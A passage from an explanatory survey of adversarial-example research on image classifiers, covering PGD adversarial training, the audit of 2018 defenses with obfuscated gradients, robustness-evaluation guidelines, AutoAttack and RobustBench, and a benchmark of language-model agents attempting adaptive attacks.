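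In the paper's abstract, Mądry and colleagues nevertheless promised "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". The formula would give such a guarantee if someone could show that the true inner maximum was low, but PGD can only show that it is at least as high as the highest loss found. If 100,000 random starts on a single image produce no outlier, that suggests that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to one. A cleverer attacker could still reach a rare maximum by starting elsewhere or following a different loss, and ten images are a small sample. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. They called PGD their "optimal" first-order adversary in one version of the paper and "reliable" in the revised version.

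Their own MNIST results show that small differences in loss can matter. A single 40-step run of PGD left the trained network with 93.2% accuracy. Twenty restarts of 40 steps reduced this to 90.4%, and twenty restarts of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3%. When an image lies close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can change the network's prediction.

### Results on digits and photographs

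The small MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. After ordinary training, it reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. After PGD training, it reached 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM. Mądry and colleagues also tested it against PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and it scored 94.0%. Its robust accuracy, meaning the share of test images it still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, was 89.3% under repeated PGD.

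For CIFAR-10, the MIT researchers compared a standard network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255.

| Network and training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
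| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Training on one-step FGSM attacks failed. The wide network trained this way had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM but 0% under PGD. It did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, which was a warning sign, since an attack should not make the task easier. Mądry and colleagues explained that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can learn to recognize. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes a related finding by Florian Tramèr and colleagues that the network can reach a state in which its own gradients produce "easy" adversarial examples, so training on them achieves little. With much smaller perturbation budgets, the loss is often nearly linear and one step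 can be enough.

PGD training also needed larger networks. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network with two and four filters in its convolutional layers and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. A simple boundary may separate the images but cut through the small boxes of allowed changes around them, and a boundary that avoids all the boxes has to be more complicated.

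The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence that network size matters. After PGD training, the wider network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 79.4% for the narrower one, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 2.1 points higher. PGD training also lowered the wider network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points.

The MNIST network relied partly on a peculiarity of the data. The researchers found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Each filter copied the image and set every pixel below a certain brightness to zero. A change of 0.3 turns the black background of a digit into dark grey, which such a filter can erase. Colour photographs contain every intermediate shade, so the same thresholds would destroy much of the image. Thresholds alone did not explain the network's robustness, because when the researchers built these features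 into networks by hand without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

### The public attack challenges

Mądry and colleagues then invited other researchers to attack their networks. For the *mnist challenge*, which opened in June 2017, they published the training code and the network's design but kept the weights secret. They also published a digital fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could later check that they had not swapped the network. Entrants sent in altered versions of all 10,000 test images, and the MIT group measured the secret network's accuracy on them.

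This first round tested only black-box attacks built against substitute models. When it closed in October, the best entry, from AdvGAN, had reduced accuracy on MNIST to 92.76%. AdvGAN trains a second neural network to generate the changes to the images. Tramèr had reached 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies. In the parallel *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the lowest accuracy was 63.39%, from one of the MIT group's own starting attacks, and the leaderboard lists no outside entry.

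The MIT group then released the models' weights and opened white-box leaderboards, which were a harder test. On MNIST, the group's own attack, 100-step PGD with 50 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. Over nearly four years, outside researchers brought this down to 88.00%, the lowest figure when the challenge closed to submissions in 2022. On CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04%, and the best attack by August 2018 reduced it to 44.71%.

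Some of the later progress came from running PGD better. In the DeepMind paper *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues found that the usual settings were never the best on any dataset or model they had tested over the previous year. They also showed how PGD can move towards a label it cannot reach. In a simple example with three classes, only one wrong label is reachable within the budget, but half of all random starts lead towards the other. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time, whereas one attempt at each wrong label always succeeds. Their attack, which targets each wrong label in turn, reduced the MIT networks' accuracy to 88.36% on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD with carefully chosen settings reduced MNIST accuracy slightly further, to 88.21%.

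*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) gave PGD more varied starting points by first pushing the network's outputs in different directions. With more steps and restarts as well, this attack lowered the network's accuracy to 88.13% on MNIST and 44.00% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.31% and 46.06% under plain PGD with 20 restarts. Random restarts had therefore missed some errors, but counting them lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

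Attacks that used no gradients gave results similar to those of gradient-based attacks. This matters because defensive distillation had failed once attackers got around its useless gradients. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) attacked the released networks with black-box queries, which reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure almost matches the 47.04% from the first white-box PGD attack, so PGD's limited success probably did not result from hidden gradients. A 2018 audit of defenses also did not break adversarial training, and *Decoupling Direction and Norm* called it the only defense shown to be "somewhat robust".

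The conjecture was nearly right for these two networks. Attacks stronger than PGD lowered its estimates by no more than about three points. PGD also remained a useful test on larger images. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD with a fixed step size often ends up cycling among the same few points. Even so, its estimates on ImageNet models were typically within 1% of those from a combination of attacks that required much more computation.

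### How close were robust networks?

Mądry and colleagues wrote in their introduction that "secure neural networks are within reach", and in their conclusion, more cautiously, that robust models "may be within current reach". Their MNIST results gave some grounds for optimism, at least for simple images and one kind of change, but their CIFAR-10 results did not. The best network misclassified 12.7% of clean photographs and 54.2% of those altered by 20-step PGD, so the attack succeeded on nearly half of the images the network would otherwise have classified correctly. Mądry and colleagues called this level of robustness "still far from satisfactory".

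The MIT researchers expected larger networks and further work along these lines to close the gap, but making the layers ten times wider had added only 2.1 points. Robust accuracy later rose to about 66% for several networks from 2020 to 2022 listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Those networks still failed on roughly a third of the test images when an attacker could shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range, the same limit as in the MIT work.

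## Why did seven of nine defenses at a leading 2018 conference fail?

Seven of the nine defenses failed because they gave attackers useless gradients without eliminating adversarial examples, much as defensive distillation had done. All nine came from papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Anish Athalye of MIT tested them with Carlini and Wagner of Berkeley. They reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that their attacks defeated six of the defenses completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training, the MIT method, was one of the two that held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

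### How the audit chose and tested the defenses

In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defense papers at ICLR that year and examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. The four they left out included two with certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's output on a given input. A third, by Tramèr and colleagues, claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine, by Xingjun Ma and colleagues, was not strictly a defense. They proposed a measure for studying adversarial examples, but also argued that a detector based on it would be hard to evade.

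For each defense, the auditors first reproduced the designers' results using the designers' own attacks, then built stronger ones. They assumed a white-box attacker who could not see the random numbers drawn during a test. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 images and had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder. They showed their results to the designers and published their code.

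According to a report carried by Zeus News, Athalye, then a first-year graduate student, put up a web page claiming to have "broken" seven of the papers three days after the conference accepted them. The report mentions some academic dispute over details of the claims, but little over whether neural networks in general are vulnerable.

### Three kinds of useless gradient

Gradient masking can arise by accident, as in one-step adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used "obfuscated gradients" for the case where the design of the defense makes masking inevitable, whether or not the designers intended it. They found three kinds:

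- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The usual cause is an operation such as rounding, which has no useful slope, but numerical errors can have the same effect.
- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that alter the image or the network at random on every run. A gradient computed on one run may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that put the image through a long loop of computation. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the passes together. If each of 100 passes contributes a factor of 0.5, the product is about 10⁻³⁰, and if each contributes a factor of 2, it is about 10³⁰.

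### Attacking an image-cleaning step

Many of the defenses tried to clean an image before classifying it. If g is the cleaning step and f an ordinary classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)). For a harmless image, g(x) should be close to x. The slope of the output with respect to a pixel is the slope of f at the cleaned image multiplied by the slope of g. If g rounds pixel values, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too and doesn't indicate how PGD should change the pixels.

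The answer was a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real g when computing the system's output, but replaces it with a similar, smoother function when computing the gradient. Since g(x) is close to x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The gradient at an image x̂ becomes

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

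Suppose g rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, and f is a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of plus or minus 0.01. The cleaned image has a score of 0.5, and any score above zero means "cat". The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.03. Two of the pixels have positive weights and values of 0.46 and 0.43.

1. The attacker runs the cleaning step, which turns 0.46 into 0.5 and 0.43 into 0.4.
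2. The attacker computes the gradient of f at the cleaned image. The slope is 0.01 for both pixels, whereas the true slope through the rounding is zero.
3. The attacker applies this gradient to the original image and lowers both values, in several small steps, to 0.43 and 0.40.
4. The system cleans the altered image, and both values become 0.4.

Rounding cancels the change to one pixel but enlarges the change to the other from 0.03 to 0.1. If the image's values are spread evenly, about 30% of them, or about 920, cross a rounding threshold in this way. Each lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01, for a total of 0.92, the same as without the cleaning step. The score falls to −0.42 and the label changes.

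In a deep network the slopes vary from place to place, so the stand-in gives only a rough gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that this gradient was still good enough when the attack took many steps. The real g must stay in the forward computation, because otherwise the attacker is optimizing against a different system. When they replaced g in both the forward and backward computations, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times weaker against another.

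*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a University of Tübingen textbook, uses JPEG compression as its example. JPEG rounds numbers internally, which blocks the gradient, but the decompressed image is almost the same as the original, so an attacker can substitute the identity function for JPEG when computing gradients. Cropping and rescaling have ordinary gradients, so they need no substitute.

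### Averaging and changing variables

Against random defenses, Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had earlier helped develop for physical objects that fool classifiers from many angles. If the defense applies a random transformation t to the image, the attacker tries to change the average output over all such transformations. The gradient of that average is the average of the gradients:

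∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

At every step, the attacker draws several random transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. If the true slope for a pixel is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, a single gradient has the correct sign about 63% of the time. Averaging 10 gradients raises this to about 85%, and averaging 25 raises it to about 95%.

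For long loops, the auditors could change variables. They wrote the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the cleaning loop g does not change, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then leave out the loop and search over z using the gradient of f(h(z)). For example, if g replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce, that network can serve as h.

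### Results for each defense

The table gives accuracy under attack. The L∞ budget was 0.031, as in the MIT work, except for cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015. For the input transformations and Defense-GAN, the auditors measured perturbations by L2 distance instead.

| Defense | Images | Gradient problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
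| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, partly stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
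| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so the auditors used as a stand-in a ramp that rises gradually above the threshold. The designers' own attack had reduced accuracy to 50%. BPDA reduced it to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget.

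Guo and colleagues tried five input transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colours, JPEG compression, and two ways of rebuilding an image from parts. In their tests, the strongest kept more than 60% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG, and both together against the two rebuilding methods. These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues noted that rebuilding images from patches might be a stronger defense if the attacker did not know exactly how it worked.

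Ma's measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, describes how far an image lies from its neighbours in the network's representation. The auditors broke this defense with Carlini–Wagner examples that had a large confidence margin and were built without regard to the detector. At a budget of 0.015, the classifier labelled only 2% of these images correctly, and the detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

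Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off some of the network's units on each run. Its designers had tested it only with one-step attacks that used a single random sample. The auditors reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging ten gradients at every step and fixing a division by numbers close to zero. That result depends partly on chance, because a random network may misclassify an image once and classify it correctly the next time. Even when the auditors counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, accuracy was below 10%.

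Xie and colleagues enlarged each ImageNet image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a 331 by 331 pixel frame, which allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack they tested used a small fixed set of these combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". EOT avoids trying them all by drawing a new sample at each step, which also keeps the attack from overfitting to one fixed set. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network chose the attacker's target label in ten out of ten trials.

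PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one nearby. The designers reported 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack on the whole system because of the computation required and vanishing gradients. The auditors used BPDA to bypass PixelDefend's loop and reduced accuracy to 9%. They did not attack exactly the same system, because they used a newer version of the generative model for which a trained copy was available.

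Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, trains a network on adversarial examples and pushes its logits for clean and altered images closer together. Athalye and colleagues could not lower its claimed accuracy, but the claim was modest because Na's team had already tested the defense with a strong attack. At the same perturbation budget, PGD adversarial training kept more than 70% accuracy.

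In their talk, Athalye and colleagues credited the designers of the seven broken defenses with a serious effort at testing and noted that most of the papers gave about half their space to evaluation. But several designers treated the difficulty of computing a gradient as evidence of security and did not look for a way around it. This oversight is a reason to test defenses with adaptive attacks.

### The 55% entry

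Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, trains a generator G that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image of a digit. To classify an image, the system searches for the z whose output G(z) is closest to that image, then classifies G(z) instead. The designers expected G to produce only normal digits, so that the search would remove any adversarial change.

Athalye and colleagues searched for adversarial examples among the outputs of Defense-GAN's generator and found one for every image they tried. These needed changes only 1.46 times as large as those that fooled an undefended network. If Defense-GAN's own search for the closest generator output were perfect, it would return each of these images unchanged and the classifier would mislabel it, so the idea behind the defense offered almost no protection. But the real search was imperfect and often moved the image to a different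 output, which undid the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%.

Even that partial success required fairly large changes to the images. The budget of 0.0051 was the L2 distance divided by the 784 pixels in a digit image, so the L2 distance was about 4.0, just above Carlini and Wagner's threshold for a noticeable change.

Athalye and colleagues presented Defense-GAN as an open challenge in their best-paper award talk at ICML, another leading conference. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues reported solving it in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, revised 2019). They also searched among the generator's outputs, but looked for images that the classifier got wrong on average when they added random noise. Such images are more likely to still fool the classifier despite small errors in Defense-GAN's search. Accuracy fell to 3% at the same budget, or 5%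 with the designers' original settings, which showed that the earlier 55% reflected the limits of the attack.

### Combinations with adversarial training

The designers of thermometer encoding, the input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend had also proposed combining their methods with adversarial training. The table gives results for each defense alone, so these results do not refute claims about the combinations.

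The combinations that Athalye and colleagues tested did not help. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had scored 80% against its designers' attack but only 30% against BPDA, well below the 47% for PGD adversarial training alone. Training against a weak attack had not taught the network to resist a stronger one. PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged in the talk that they had usually not tested such combinations. They relied instead on the Berkeley finding that combining weak defenses seldom makes a strong one.

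### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues described symptoms that should make researchers suspect obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list five:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can correct its direction as it goes, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
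2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can use every black-box method and also has the gradients, so those gradients must be misleading. Adversarial examples from another network reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left 80%.
3. Attacks with no limit on the size of the change succeed less than 100% of the time. An unlimited attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Yet an unlimited attack fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5% of the time.
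4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. Blind guessing in a space with thousands of dimensions should be much less efficient than following a useful slope.
5. A larger budget does not make attacks more successful. The larger region contains every change that the smaller one allowed, so it must contain at least as many adversarial examples.

Each sign shows that an attack has performed worse than it should, but an attack can still be too weak when none of the five appears. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, although every defense they knew of that masked gradients showed at least one.

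### A defense that passed all five checks

Researchers nevertheless began to use the signs as a test, which a defense passed if it showed none of them. Popovic and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how much to add during adversarial training. Its designers had run the five checks and found none of the signs.

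Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, the ordinary adversarially trained network kept 50.9% accuracy. One version with noise in the weights seemed more robust, keeping 60.6%. But when the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, that version's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in every version they tested, across two budgets and two kinds of network.

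The noisy networks were still considerably robust because they had also been trained adversarially, but the noise made them less robust. The noise may have weakened the attacks used in training as well as those used in testing, as with thermometer encoding. Popovic and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the noisy network's higher accuracy on clean images, 82.0% versus 78.1%. They recommended adding EOT attacks to the checks and warned that even this might not catch every case.

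Other researchers have tried to test the attack directly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes automatic checks for six ways in which a gradient attack can go wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), by a team including Zimmermann, Brendel, Carlini and Tramèr, instead plants adversarial examples for the attack to find. The test keeps all of a network's layers except the last and trains a new last layer for each test image to separate slightly altered copies of the image from copies at the edge of the perturbation budget. Every copy at the edge is then a known adversarial example, so an attack that finds no adversarial examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

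The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. If an evaluation fails the test, the designers' attack provides little evidence that the defense is strong, though the failure does not prove that the defense is weak.

Researchers still use the warning signs in defense papers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses three such checks to argue that its method does not obfuscate gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues the same because transferred attacks failed where white-box attacks succeeded, but acknowledges that a full adaptive evaluation is still needed. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that incorrect gradients have reappeared in defenses that clean images with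 diffusion models, a newer version of the approach behind PixelDefend. It found no single procedure that detects gradient masking across deterministic and random defenses, models that handle several kinds of input, and AI agents.

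## What rules for testing defenses came out of these failures?

The central rule is that a claim of robustness deserves belief only after people who know exactly how the defense works have tried hard to break it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned this and several related rules into a guide for designers, readers and reviewers. Its nine authors, from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, included Carlini and Athalye, who had broken earlier defenses, and Papernot and Mądry, who had designed some.

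### The rules and the reasons for them

Designers should state a threat model because nobody can test a claim of robustness without one. "Our network is robust" is trivially false if the attacker may replace the whole picture, and impossible to refute if the designers can call any successful attack unfair afterwards. A single experiment can refute a more specific claim, such as "Our network keeps 50% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 8/255."

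Researchers testing a defense should assume that the attacker knows how it works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after a work published in 1883. They publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. A designer of defenses may also keep a small secret, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each image meet both conditions. A fixed secret vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

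Attackers must also stay within the defense's stated threat model. For example, shifting every pixel value in a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.1 makes a change with an L2 size of about 5.5, so it does not refute a defense that claims to resist changes of up to 1.5. Carlini and colleagues considered attacks outside the threat model useful because they show how narrow a defense is, but did not count them as breaks.

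The guide also tells designers to try as hard as they can to defeat their own work. They claim that no attack succeeds, and only serious attempts that fail can support that claim. Random testing is a poor substitute because an opponent may search directly for rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Designers who have spent months on a defense are also quick to take a failed attack as evidence that the defense works, even when the attack failed because of a bug.

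A defense has to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after the defense is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. Running a strong published attack with its default settings doesn't qualify, because its inventors tuned it on earlier defenses. An adaptive attacker works out why existing attacks fail against this defense, then changes the loss, the gradient or the search to get around the obstacle. Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors solely to show that some detectors failed even against it, and they later regretted not making this clear.

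Finally, designers should release their code and the trained network they tested. A short conference paper can't describe every detail, and a subtle mistake in a test may be visible only in the code. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner audited the 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

The rest of the guide is a checklist of common mistakes, each of which had spoiled several published evaluations. Designers should double the number of attack steps to see whether more attacks succeed, and should not test only with the attack they used in training. If an earlier defense had a reported accuracy of 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, designers should compare their own result with 80%.

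Carlini and colleagues warned that the checklist was "neither necessary nor sufficient", and its first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. PGD adversarial training was one of the strongest defenses known but did not satisfy every item, and a worthless defense could satisfy them all.

### Counting the worst case for each image

One item on the checklist is to count an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. Suppose a researcher tries two attacks on ten images, all of which the network normally classifies correctly. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B on images 3 to 6. A table that lists the attacks separately shows 60% accuracy for each. But an attacker can try both on every image and use whichever works. Together they fool the network on images 1 to 6, so the right figure is 40%.

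As a formula, the robust accuracy is

meanₓ minₐ f(a(x)),

where a(x) is image x after attack a, and f is 1 if the network's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is 0 for images 1 to 6 and 1 for images 7 to 10, which gives a mean of 0.4. Averaging over the images first and then taking the lower result gives 0.6. Carlini and colleagues noted that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined figure.

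### Thirteen more defenses

Defense designers soon took up adaptive testing, but often did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defenses tested adaptively had risen from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from three leading machine learning conferences.

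Those shares come from three attack papers that covered ten, nine and thirteen defenses, so they are more reliable as evidence of a trend than as rates for the whole field. "Nearly all" is also generous, since Tramèr and colleagues found no explicit adaptive analysis in three of the thirteen papers. They chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, before they knew the results. "Circumvented" meant that accuracy fell well below the published claim, though not always to zero.

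One of the thirteen defenses, by Verma and Swami, was based on error-correcting codes. Each class has a code of ones and zeros, and a separate network predicts each digit. The system then chooses the class with the nearest code. If "cat" is 11001 and "dog" is 00111, an attacker who flips the first digit of "cat" gets 01001, which is still closer to "cat" than to "dog". Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

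Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious because the designers also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. Accuracy should have fallen to about 10%, the level of random guessing. The designers had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that they were not masking gradients, but Tramèr and colleagues took it as evidence that they were, and suspected that something in the computation was disrupting the gradient.

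Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the code. The code squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm and applied the softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. This sequence is very sensitive to rounding errors. They removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm and switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, and kept any adversarial example that appeared along the way, which reduced accuracy to under 5%.

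A defense by Yin and colleagues was a harder case because its designers seemed to have done everything right. It has one detector for each class, chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' adaptive attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose "cat" is correct and scores 4, while "dog" scores 1. A change that raises "dog" to 5 and "cat" to 6 looks like progress by this measure, but the system still answers "cat".

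Tramèr and colleagues instead maximized the target class's lead over every other class. With the detector set to reject 5% of harmless images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary PGD adversarial training. More steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more point, so the defense probably had some robustness.

Other defenses took even less ingenuity to break. Pang and colleagues had trained a group of networks to disagree in their less likely answers, and reported 48% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, and using 250 steps instead of ten reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind of search reduced it to 0%. Tramèr and colleagues used only techniques other researchers had already published, so they concluded that designers had the tools they needed but applied them poorly.

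### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, at the University of Tübingen, drew a different lesson from the same problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could get a test wrong. They blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defense. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

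- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and returns to the best point found so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss and tries nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

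AutoAttack applies the per-image rule by counting an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 31.2% under the strongest single attack and 29.4% under all four combined.

The second attack's loss is unaffected by the scale of the logits, which had made defensive distillation look strong. In its simplest form it is

−(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

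where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 5 and 0 and the first is correct, the loss is −5/10, or −0.5. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves it at −0.5. Against one published network, the cross-entropy version left 79.7% accuracy and this one left 41.2%.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. They used it to re-test over 50 networks from 35 papers. For the 49 networks that used no randomness, they found lower accuracy than the designers had reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than ten points in 13 cases. In the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the designers had run PGD with 180 restarts.

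*RobustBench* (2020) described a public leaderboard that scores every network with AutoAttack, so designers can't make a defense look better by choosing a weak test. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the leaderboard the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness, but objects that it includes no ordinary networks for comparison.

Designers can also tailor a defense to a fixed test. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an informal "no-free-lunch theorem," which says that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. In its acknowledgements, *RobustBench* thanks its reviewers for making the discussion of standardized and adaptive attacks more balanced.

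### Can a machine carry out an adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues claimed that nobody can automate adaptive attacks and that no tool could test every defense thoroughly. They noted that AutoAttack had covered four of the thirteen defenses they studied and had only partly succeeded against two that they had broken completely.

A defense can look much stronger against a standard attack than against one designed for it, as the results for k-winners-take-all show. This defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output change abruptly and the gradients nearly useless to an attacker. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 18.5%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image.

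The comparison is less one-sided for ME-Net, which discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. On adversarially trained versions, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 26.3%, while the hand-designed attack reduced it to 32%. The two teams may not have tested identical networks in either case, but a hand-designed attack is evidently not always stronger.

The no-free-lunch argument applies most clearly to a fixed attack like AutoAttack. An AI agent that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack for it could, in principle, adapt as a person does. Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this task in *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 from a self-study course, whose code is deliberately easy to analyse. An agent succeeded if it reduced a network's accuracy to below half its normal level.

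Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, succeeded against 11 of the 51 published implementations and 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the exercises, with 18, but worse on the published code, where Carlini and colleagues gave its total as 6 in one place and 9 in another. Success on clean teaching examples therefore did not reliably predict success on real research code.

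The researchers divided the task into four steps, which show where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the published code:

1. It got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in a usable form.
2. It made 22 of them differentiable, so that it could compute gradients.
3. It produced a working one-step attack on 13.
4. It extended this to a successful PGD attack on 11.

Many of the failures were ordinary programming problems. No model succeeded against any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have. But when a defense had obfuscated gradients that pointed in a useless direction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. It could often carry out a standard attack but failed when the attack had to be adapted. Even giving the models a published paper that explained how to break the defense did not help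 much.

These results support the 2020 claim for agents in early 2025. They don't show that automation is impossible, and they provide little evidence about the more capable models released since. The informal theorem doesn't rule out automation either, because a defense might also defeat any particular human expert.

### Does peer review enforce the rules?

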